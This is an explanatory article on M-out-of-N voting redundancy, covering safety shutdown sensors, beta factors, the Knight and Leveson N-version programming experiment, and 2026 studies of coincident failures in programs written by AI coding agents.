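# M-out-of-N voting redundancy and ensembles of AI components

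## Voting among redundant channels in a safety shutdown system

M-out-of-N voting redundancy is a way to build a dependable system from parts that sometimes fail. Engineers run N parts, called channels, side by side on the same job, and the system acts when at least M of them call for action. This is written MooN, so 2oo3 ("two out of three") means that at least two of three channels must call for action. A channel can be a sensor, a computer, a program or an AI model, and the arithmetic of the vote is the same for all of them. Most of the benefit depends on how often the channels fail together, which varies a great deal.

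A safety shutdown system in a chemical plant might keep the pressure in a vessel below a limit. A sensor measures the pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with the limit, and a valve cuts off the feed when the reading is too high. The sensor can fail in two ways. If it reads low while the pressure rises past the limit, the plant keeps running when it should shut down, which engineers call a dangerous failure. If it reads high while the pressure is safe, the plant shuts down unnecessarily, which is a spurious trip. A system with several sensors also needs a voter, usually inside the logic unit, which counts the channels signalling for a shutdown and triggers one when the count reaches M.

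Suppose that each sensor misses 1 real demand in 100 (p = 0.01) and has a 1 in 100 chance of a false alarm on each check when the pressure is normal (q = 0.01). Assume also failure independence, meaning that one channel's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Four common arrangements then compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Dangerous failure | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | p = 0.01 | q = 0.01 |
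| 1oo2 | p² = 0.0001 | 2q − q² = 0.0199 |
| 2oo2 | 2p − p² = 0.0199 | q² = 0.0001 |
| 2oo3 | 3p² − 2p³ ≈ 0.0003 | 3q² − 2q³ ≈ 0.0003 |

A 1oo2 pair misses a demand only when both sensors miss it, but either sensor alone can stop the plant, so spurious trips are nearly double those of a single sensor. A 2oo2 pair trips only when both sensors signal, so it has fewer spurious trips but is less likely than a single sensor to shut the plant down when needed. Adding a third sensor and using 2oo3 voting is attractive because it reduces spurious trips to about one sixty-seventh of the 1oo2 rate, although it triples dangerous failures.

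The table treats p as fixed. In a real plant, a sensor that has failed dangerously often gives no sign until somebody tests it or the pressure rises, so the probability of a hidden failure rises between tests. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, average this probability over the interval between tests. If λ is the rate of hidden failures and τ is the length of the interval, the average failure probability of one channel is λτ/2. Leaving shared failures aside, the average is (λτ)²/3 for 1oo2 and (λτ)² for 2oo3. Setting λτ/2 to 0.01 gives 0.00013 and 0.0004, a third more than the table, because channels tested on the same date also reach their highest failure probability on the same date. The table's figures are close enough for what follows.

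### Triple modular redundancy

In triple modular redundancy (TMR), three channels compute the same output and a voter passes on the majority value. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956. He fed the same data to three copies of a machine and took the majority result as true. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) worked out the scheme for computers that could not be repaired in use, such as those in space.

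Their formula takes two lines. Let R be the probability that one channel gives the right yes-or-no output. The majority is right if all three channels are right, which has probability R³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3R²(1 − R). The sum is

R³ + 3R²(1 − R) = 3R² − 2R³.

Subtracting R gives the vote's gain over a single channel, R(1 − R)(2R − 1), which is positive when R is above 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative below it. The majority is right 97.2% of the time when each channel is right 90% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time.

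Triplicating a whole computer can make it less reliable on a long mission. If the mission lasts as long as the computer's mean time to failure, its reliability is about 0.37, and triplication would reduce that to about 0.31. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore divided the computer into triplicated modules, each far more reliable than the whole, with a vote after each. With 60 modules and perfect voters, the same computer reached a reliability of 0.95.

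Voters can also fail. If the voter errs with probability ε and each copy of the machine with probability η, von Neumann put the output's probability of error at ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). For the pressure sensors, a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands would raise the 2oo3 figure from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and most of the remaining risk would come from the voter. Once ε reaches one sixth, triplication cannot improve on any copy that errs less than half the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters as well, so that the computer could survive the failure of one voter. They also found that dividing the computer into smaller modules eventually stops improving reliability, because each new module needs its own voters. With endless division, reliability falls to zero.

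All of this assumes that the channels fail independently. Von Neumann stated that his favourable formula holds when the errors on the three inputs are independent and the inputs ought to agree. Without those conditions, he could only give a bound of ε + 3η, which is higher than the error of one machine.

### Failures that strike several channels together

That assumption can fail in many ways for pressure sensors. In an example from Rausand and Lundteigen, two sensors read the vessel through the same tap, and solids plug it. A technician might also miscalibrate both sensors. Either event is a common-mode failure, in which several channels fail at once for a shared reason. Standards often call this a common-cause failure, and some writers use "common-mode" only when the channels also fail in the same way.

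Analysts usually quantify common-cause failures with the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that the analyst assumes will affect all channels together. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, is treated as independent.

If β = 5% for the same sensors, the shared part of the failure probability is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The independent part falls to 0.0095 per channel, which contributes 0.0095² ≈ 0.0001 in a 1oo2 pair and about 0.0003 in a 2oo3 group. The totals are roughly 0.0006 and 0.0008. If failures were fully independent, adding a second sensor in a 1oo2 pair would make dangerous failures a hundred times rarer, but with the shared part they become only about seventeen times rarer. More sensors hardly help, because the shared 0.0005 remains, so the gain can never exceed 1/β, which here is 20. Spurious trips also have a shared part,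 since a fault that makes every sensor read high will trip a 2oo2 pair as easily as a 1oo2 pair.

The model assumes that every shared event disables every channel, which is why Rausand and Lundteigen arrive at the same shared term for 1oo2 and 2oo3. This assumption is crude, because real events sometimes disable only two of three sensors, which defeats a 2oo3 vote but leaves a 1oo3 group working.

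### Random and systematic failures in IEC 61508

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general international standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. Particular industries base their own standards on it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For systems that act only on demand, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the bands: SIL 1 covers average failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 goes down to 0.001, SIL 3 to 0.0001 and SIL 4 to 0.00001. One sensor with p = 0.01 is at the safest end of the SIL 1 band. Two or three of them with a beta of 5% fall in the SIL 3 band, although the logic unit and the valve use up part of the failure probability allowed for the whole function.

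The standard distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures occur when components break down at unpredictable times, and engineers can calculate their probability from failure rates. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, a design error or a software bug. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), a draft of the standard's Part 6, called it impracticable to model systematic failures such as those of software. The standard instead prescribes development techniques, stricter at higher levels, that should make mistakes rare. A calculation with beta therefore covers only hardware. If three identical controllers run the same program, they share every bug in it, and when a bug produces a wrong output in all three, the vote will accept it. N-version programming,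 which Knight and Leveson tested with 27 programs, attempts to extend voting to such design faults.

Part 6 estimates beta with a checklist of 37 yes-or-no questions. In the 1997 draft, sensors that work on different physical principles earn 7.5 points, separate routes for all signal cables earn 3, and having different people maintain each channel at different times earns 2.5. Passing recognised environmental tests earns 20. A score of 120 or more gives sensors a beta of 1%, and a score below 45 gives 10%. IEC had no data on shared hardware failures to calibrate the scores against and said they rested on "engineering judgement". Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores look arbitrary, that even designers find many of the questions hard to answer, and that a plant can fix one or two weaknesses without changing its beta.

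The second edition (IEC, 2010), published twelve years after the first, kept the range of 1% to 10%. IEC is preparing a third edition and scheduled voting on Part 2 to close on 13 November 2026. The draft of Part 6 (IEC, 2025) adds ways of estimating beta for channels on one circuit board and for complex chips, and guidance on working out failure rates from field experience.

### Beta factors measured in the field

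Field data suggest that the checklist's range is too low for some equipment. For the research institute SINTEF, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and classified each failure with the plant's staff. Among 917 pressure transmitters, they found 44 dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught, 13 of which occurred in four common cause events.

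In the largest event, five transmitters gave wrong readings because the measuring principle was unclear and staff had calibrated them incorrectly. Three more had their measuring range set in reverse. Clogged tubing disabled another three, all close together, and the last two read low for unknown reasons. At least eight of the thirteen failures therefore came from how people set up and calibrated the instruments, and a third sensor from the same batch, handled by the same people, would probably have failed in the same way.

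Dividing 13 by 44 gives a beta of 30%, but that overstates the risk to any one voted group, because the reviewers counted transmitters that shared a cause of failure even when they served different safety functions. Two other estimators gave 21% and 19%. Hauge and colleagues settled on 15% for process transmitters, compared with 6% in the 2013 edition of the industry's data handbook. For the other equipment groups they suggested 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the handbook. These figures are averages over few events, and plants varied widely. For shutdown valves, the estimates ran from 5% at one installation to 40% at another. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since revised its beta values using much more data.

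At 15% rather than 5%, the shared part of the example rises to 0.0015, and the totals come to about 0.0016 for 1oo2 and 0.0017 for 2oo3. Both arrangements drop from the SIL 3 band to SIL 2. The pair would be a hundred times better than a single channel if its channels failed independently, but here it is only about six times better. The two arrangements are now so close on dangerous failures that a designer might as well choose between them on spurious trips.

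In their field study, Hauge and colleagues regard practically all common-cause failures as systematic, yet the beta model computes their rate as a fixed share of the random hardware failure rate. IEC conceded that the justification for linking the two rates was "tenuous", but suggested that the link might hold because hardware that breaks more often needs more repairs, and every repair is another chance for somebody to make a mistake.

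### Defences against shared failures

A shared failure needs a root cause, such as sand in a pipe or a faulty calibration procedure, and a coupling factor that exposes several channels to it, such as a common location or technician. Engineers can remove the root cause, which also makes each channel more reliable on its own, or remove the coupling factor, which makes the channels' failures closer to independent.

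Separating the channels guards against failures caused by their shared surroundings. If each pressure sensor has its own tap, a plug of solids blocks only one sensor, and separate cable routes likewise limit physical damage to one channel. Staggering tests and maintenance guards against mistakes by staff who work on every channel. The checklist in the 1997 draft gives credit when staff finish work on one channel and let its automatic diagnostics run before anyone touches the next, so that a bad adjustment can show up while the other channels still work.

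Automatic diagnostics can also catch a shared failure that develops gradually. In IEC's example, a cooling fan serving all the channels stops. The channels warm up at different rates, so the second may fail tens of minutes after the first, and a diagnostic test that detects the first failure can shut the plant down in time. The same draft warns against leaving a simple 2oo3 group running with one failed channel, because a second failure would let two bad channels outvote the good one. A system that switches to 1oo2 after the first failure avoids this.

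Diversity, meaning different means of performing the same function, goes further than the other defences because it can also keep channels from sharing design weaknesses. However, Hauge and colleagues note that the more kinds of device a plant has, the less practice its technicians get on each, which makes new human errors more likely. They see a good case for diversity in level measurement, where changing fluid densities can disrupt any single measuring principle. They expect less benefit for pressure transmitters, which work in much the same way across operating conditions.

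## Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Running several identical copies of a program can help against bugs that depend on the momentary state of the machine, even though the copies share all their bugs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and survived 82% of software failures. But a mistake in the logic, such as a forgotten case, makes every copy fail.

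In 1977 Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) proposed N-version programming as a remedy. Several people or teams write programs separately from one specification, the programs run on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority output. Avizienis and Chen hoped that separate programmers would make different mistakes. Many analysts went further and assumed that the programs would fail independently, which would make the probability of N programs failing together roughly proportional to the Nth power of the probability of one failing.

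Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports that supporters expected that each program could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that developers could test the programs by comparing their outputs, without working out the right answers. One proposal involved mail-order software from hobbyists. Airbus was already using two different programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310's wings, but nobody had run an experiment designed to test the assumption that such programs fail independently.

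### The launch-interceptor experiment

John Knight taught at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine. Nine of his students and eighteen of hers each wrote a Pascal program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane and checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It then combined the results to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

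Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification after an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute, which used the same task, revealed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions by email. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

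The 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. A 28th program, which had already been tested on several million cases, supplied the correct answers. For each input, a program produced 241 true-or-false values, most of them intermediate results. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and they estimated that a million such events would equal about twenty years of operation.

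The programs were reliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of the inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times.

If failures were independent, the probability that two given programs fail on the same input would be the product of their failure rates. Adding these products over all 351 pairs, and correcting for inputs on which three or more programs fail, gives about 127 inputs with a coincident failure, meaning that at least two programs fail. There were 1,255. The excess grows with the number of programs involved:

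| Programs failing on the same input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 126 | 551 |
| Three | 0.45 | 343 |
| Four to eight | 0.001 | 361 |

To test whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson divided the difference between the observed and expected counts by the standard deviation, about 11. They obtained z = 100.51, which implies an expected count of 126, slightly below the count calculated from their printed failure rates. A value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

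Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would most likely never have failed together in the million tests.

Voting still helped a great deal. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged over every possible group of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 698 inputs per million and a 2oo3 group on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the improvement would have been about 640-fold. Results varied widely, and some groups of three did considerably worse than some single programs.

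### The faults that programmers shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One fault was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees at either end point and 180 degrees at the middle one. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did.

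In another shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the computers kept only a limited number of digits. Near 0 and 180 degrees, the cosine changes so slowly that different angles can have cosines that look equal. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one program fail on only eight inputs. Whether two programs share a mistake is therefore a poor predictor of how often they will fail together.

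Knight and Leveson attributed the missing 180-degree case to a poor grasp of geometry and the cosine fault to ignorance of numerical analysis. They did not think a vague specification was to blame, since the earlier trial had exposed its ambiguities, although vague specifications were the main source of common faults in many other experiments. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

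### Why separately written programs fail together

A model that appeared a year before the journal paper explains how hard inputs produce coincident failures even if the programmers never influence each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that such a program fails on input x. Two programs drawn separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the inputs that the system meets in use, the probability of a joint failure is

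E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Suppose that θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest. One program then fails with probability 0.001. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, a hundred times higher. For a majority vote among three programs, the formula for triple modular redundancy holds on each input separately, so the vote fails with probability 3θ² − 2θ³ = 0.028 on the hard inputs and 0.00028 overall. Voting therefore cuts the failure probability of a single program by a factor of about 3.6, compared with 333 if failures were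 independent.

In Knight and Leveson's data, two randomly chosen programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million. If failures were independent, the rate would be only 0.5 per million, the square of the average failure rate, so nearly all the joint failures come from the variance term. Still, only about 2% of one program's failures were shared with the other, which would be a low beta factor for pressure sensors. This small share matters so much because the programs were so reliable that independent failures would have coincided extremely rarely.

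Adding programs improves reliability less than the independence model predicts. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which every program is correct on the same 99% or so of inputs, and up to 10% of programs fail on each remaining input. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take 17 programs, whereas the independence model calls for five. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs. A vote can then do worse than a single program, even when the average program is very reliable.

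An input can be hard because of how the task is structured, even if people don't find it confusing. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes how this structure can hide errors and then expose them in several programs at once. Suppose an output is true if any one of ten conditions is true. A program that gets one condition wrong still gives the right output whenever another condition is true. Two programs with unrelated errors will therefore both tend to fail on the inputs where all the other conditions are false. The launch-interceptor task has many of these "or" operations, and Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect. This is a good reason not to apply the figure of 1,255 to other kinds of software.

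### Making the programs differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programs come from the same population. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, for example in different languages or with different kinds of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability that a program of each kind fails on the same input becomes

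E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance that replaces the variance can be negative. If method A leads to failures on one set of inputs and method B on a completely different set, a program written with A and one written with B never fail together, which is better than failing independently.

Negative dependence does occur. In a reactor-protection software experiment that Bishop reviews, one program's fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and another's could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so the two were never wrong together. But nobody knows how to produce this at will. Littlewood and Miller estimated a positive covariance from Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one from a second experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, though Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Estimating the difficulty functions requires many programs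 written by each method, and a real project has two or three in all.

Even a positive covariance can be smaller than the variance it replaces. Littlewood and colleagues therefore expect a 1oo2 pair written with two different methods to be more reliable than a pair written with one, provided that the methods are equally good on average. If the second method produces much worse programs, the pair may be less reliable than two programs written by the better method. The advantage is also less certain for a 2oo3 vote, because one can construct cases where mixing methods makes the system worse.

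### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The dispute was partly about what the experiment had tested. Avizienis had conjectured that programs written separately would have a "low probability" of similar errors, without saying how low. Knight and Leveson considered that too vague to test, so they tested statistical independence, which some engineers were assuming in their reliability calculations. Rejecting independence does not refute Avizienis's weaker conjecture, which is compatible with a 19-fold improvement.

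The critics also said that the students had not followed N-version programming as UCLA practised it. They called the students' work a casual classroom process with too little testing, and Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition and that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. In Kelly's experiment the average program failed on 27% of inputs, although Knight and Leveson conceded that he may have chosen difficult inputs. They also cited a study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

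The critics' best evidence was a UCLA experiment with six flight-control programs, each written in a different language. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that a voter compares outputs, and different faults can produce wrong outputs on the same input. Many of the coincident failures in their own programs came from faults that looked unrelated. The UCLA team had counted faults but not tested whether failures coincided, so its results could not contradict Knight and Leveson's. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

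Avizienis even objected to the word "experiment", arguing that it implies a repeatable procedure. Knight and Leveson had published both their procedure and their specification, which researchers used in 2026 to repeat the test with AI coding agents. A NASA-led team that included Kelly, one of the critics, had already confirmed the main result on another task. The team's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), reports that failures were again not independent among twenty programs that sixty programmers at four universities had developed for an aerospace application.

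The critics were right that the process matters. Bishop reports on a later flight-control experiment in which Lyu and a colleague used a stricter version of the UCLA method. After two rounds of acceptance testing, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. After only the first round, an average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single program, or 58 times if the voter could also correct errors while the programs ran. Better development made the programs more reliable, but those that still had faults did not fail independently.

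Knight and Leveson had concluded in 1986 only that the programs did not fail independently on their task, and they did not know whether the result would extend to other tasks. They advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems whose safety analysis assumed independence, until more evidence was available. They suggested that a larger number of programs might still reach the required reliability if engineers used a model of coincident failures to predict it.

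### Three ordinary programs or one good one

A project that can pay for three programs could instead spend the money on improving one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, accepted that programs fail together but argued that voting is still the better investment, especially where failures are expensive. He compared the improvement from voting in Knight and Leveson's data with the gap in reliability between ordinary and state-of-the-art software, which he judged to be smaller. Given the average 19-fold improvement, his case holds if tripling the effort on one program would make it less than 19 times as reliable.

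Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues tested this in 2000 by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The benefit of a 2oo3 vote fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after fifteen. They took this as support for Hatton, although by then so few coincident failures remained that the ratio is weak evidence. The NASA programs showed roughly the opposite trend. Voting improved reliability only about twofold in the operating condition where single programs failed least, on 38 inputs per million, but 64-fold in a condition where they failed on 6,387 per million. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but together they suggest that it is unsafe to assume a fixed improvement factor.

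The comparison also depends on how much extra effort improves a single program. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha compared the two strategies under a limited budget and almost always favoured one good program, according to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009). But testing has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to turn up first. Once a team has found those, a second program may improve reliability more than another year of testing. Airbus used diverse software in the A320 family's flight controls, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which Boeing considered an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

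### Failure rates too low to test

To meet regulators' limits on catastrophic failures, aircraft engineers usually aim for fewer than one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed how much a claim to meet such a target depends on assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose three programs each run once per second and fail once in a million executions. If their failures are independent, the voted system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing per hour. If nothing is known about how the failures coincide, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

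Testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently when failures are this rare. In another of their examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence predicts that a given pair will fail together once in 10 billion hours. If coincident failures actually happened once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would have only about a 9% chance of showing even one. The engineers would probably conclude that the programs were independent and rate the system about 300 times safer than it is.

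Measuring the voted system's failure rate directly, without assuming independence, is no easier. If the system fails once in 10 billion hours, ten copies on test would run for an average of 114,000 years before the first failure. A single program that has to meet the target is just as hard to test. Knight and Leveson could refute independence because their programs failed about once in 1,400 inputs and coincident failures were common enough to count. Butler and Finelli concluded that no feasible experiment could confirm independence for software as reliable as flight controls need to be.

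## Redundant programs and object detectors made with AI

Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one, which mostly limited N-version programming to safety-critical systems. Coding agents have made extra versions cheap. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it edit files, run programs and correct its mistakes. Agents from different companies could replace separate teams of programmers if the agents' programs fail on different inputs.

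Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating the launch-interceptor experiment. They ran five agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 language models in all and asked for each program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Every agent received Knight and Leveson's specification unchanged, with 15 worked examples and no suggested algorithm.

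Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Of the 21 that failed, twelve never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the agents had no chance to repair a rejected program.

In the million-input test, 27 of the 48 AI-written programs never failed, compared with six of the 27 human-written programs. (Ron and colleagues state that 24 of the human-written programs failed, but Knight and Leveson's table shows 21.) The AI-written programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, compared with 698 for the human-written programs in 1986. If they had failed independently, two or more AI-written programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429.

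### One geometry mistake in 18 programs

Most of these coincident failures came from a single mistake. One launch condition is met if three of the radar points are too spread out to fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle above 90 degrees, in which case the circumcircle is larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the limit is 8, a program with this fault reports that the points do not fit when they do.

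The published counts of failing pairs and triples imply that 18 of the 21 faulty programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. The 18 were eight of the 17 Rust programs, five of the 13 Pascal programs and five of the 18 Python programs. They came from every agent except Codex, whose 11 accepted programs never failed. Changing the language or the vendor therefore did little to prevent the mistake. The acceptance test was also unlikely to catch it, since a program that fails on 419 inputs per million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random cases.

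This error is a mistake in geometry, like the missing 180-degree case of 1986. Whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, and 30 of the 48 programs answered correctly on all 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but that is a poor explanation for this one.

Angle measurement is a better example of ambiguity. Programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured an angle the long way round and compared it with a threshold just above 180 degrees, while the reference program measured the inside angle and used a threshold just below 180. The two tests are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's required comparison function treats nearly equal numbers as equal, so the results differed in borderline cases. This probably explains the other ten coincident failures.

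### Comparing the result with 1986

There were about 3.7 times as many coincident failures as independence predicts, compared with about 10 times as many in 1986. The results for each language show that the lower ratio does not mean the agents' programs were closer to independent.

| Programs compared | Number | Expected coincident failures | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115 | 429 | 3.7 |
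| Python | 18 | 24 | 419 | 17.5 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.9 | 419 | 85 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.7 | 419 | 155 |

The observed count is the same in every language because it comes from the same 419 inputs, but the ratio of observed to expected varies ninefold. (The Shape of Code calculated somewhat higher expected counts for each language, though still far below the observed ones.) Much of the variation comes from one Python program that failed on 10,469 inputs. A program that fails so often should fairly often fail on the same inputs as others by chance, which raises the expected count. Without it, the expected count for all languages would fall from 115 to about 31. The observed count would stay at 429, because at least two other programs failed on each of those inputs, and the ratio would rise to about 14.

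The ratio also counts an input only once, whether two programs fail on it or 18. In 1986, no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input, whereas 18 of the 48 failed on each of the 419 inputs.

A better comparison is how often a second program fails on the inputs where the first one fails. Two randomly chosen agent-written programs failed together on about 57 inputs per million, or 15% of the average program's failures. For the human-written programs, the share was 2%. By this measure, the agent-written programs were much less independent, although they failed less often.

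### How much the vote helped

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single program to 131 for a group. This is a threefold improvement, compared with 19-fold for the human-written programs.

Even the threefold figure depends heavily on the worst program, which produced 56% of all the failures. That program had only about a 12% chance of passing the acceptance test, so another run of the experiment might well have excluded it. Without it, the average single program fails on 173 inputs and the average group on 123, which is 29% fewer.

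Ron and colleagues stress that 11,844 of the groups, or 68%, never failed. But 10,296 of those groups contain at least two flawless programs, which the faulty ones cannot outvote. Only the remaining 1,548 avoided failure because their faulty programs failed on different inputs.

Most of the groups that failed contain at least two programs with the circumcircle fault. A single program has a 37.5% chance of failing on the 419 inputs. Voting among three programs reduces this only to 31%, and voting among five would reduce it to about 27%. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such a small improvement when more than a third of the programs fail on an input.

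Voting was better at removing errors that only one program made. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. That protection is useful to a developer who cannot tell which program is bad. Comparing the programs' outputs before deployment could also help. Because 30 programs disagreed with 18 on the same inputs, a developer would have seen an obvious place to look for a bug, and fixing it would have prevented more failures than voting did.

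### Redundancy effectiveness on 224 problems

Measuring how many failures programs made with AI usually share requires more than one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages with three styles of prompt, five times per combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then checked the rest on ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

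They counted a program or a voting group as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. Their main measure, redundancy effectiveness, is the fraction of the gain promised by independence that voting actually delivers:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_single) / (R_indep − R_single).

R_single is the average reliability of the group's members, and R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote. R_indep is the reliability the vote would have if each program kept its own failure rate but failed independently of the others. Suppose three programs each fail one test out of 30. None passes every test, so R_single is 0. If their failures were independent, the majority would pass all 30 tests about 91% of the time. If all three fail the same test, the vote fails it too, and the gain over R_single is zero. Nogueira and colleagues added up the gains over many groups before dividing, because the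 ratio for one group can be unstable.

Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, with an effectiveness of 0.43. Voting among five raised it to 0.91, with an effectiveness of 0.44. Voting therefore achieved less than half of the expected gain, even with five programs.

Mixing models raised effectiveness the most, from 0.27 when all three programs came from one model to 0.44 when they came from at least two. Mixing languages raised it from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts from 0.41 to 0.44. Groups from a single model had higher absolute reliability, 0.92 against 0.90, but only because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of these groups.

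Failures overlapped more on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues measured the overlap between two programs in standard deviations above chance, which averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. These scores exaggerate the difference, because the same correlation gives a larger score when there are more tests. As ordinary correlation coefficients, the averages are roughly 0.7 and 0.8. Even 0.7 is far from independence, and a safety system most needs its channels to differ on edge cases.

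Stronger models had less overlap in their failures. The overlap score was 0.80 between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 between two weaker models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2. This is partly because strong models avoid simple mistakes that weak models share. On one problem, 254 programs used a slow method and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

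Programs that fail in different patterns can still share an underlying fault. In a manual inspection of about 650 faulty programs, Nogueira and colleagues found a grid problem on which 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same fault, relying on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of examining how the values were arranged. Different patterns still help the vote, because a majority can be right on each test even if every program has the same fault.

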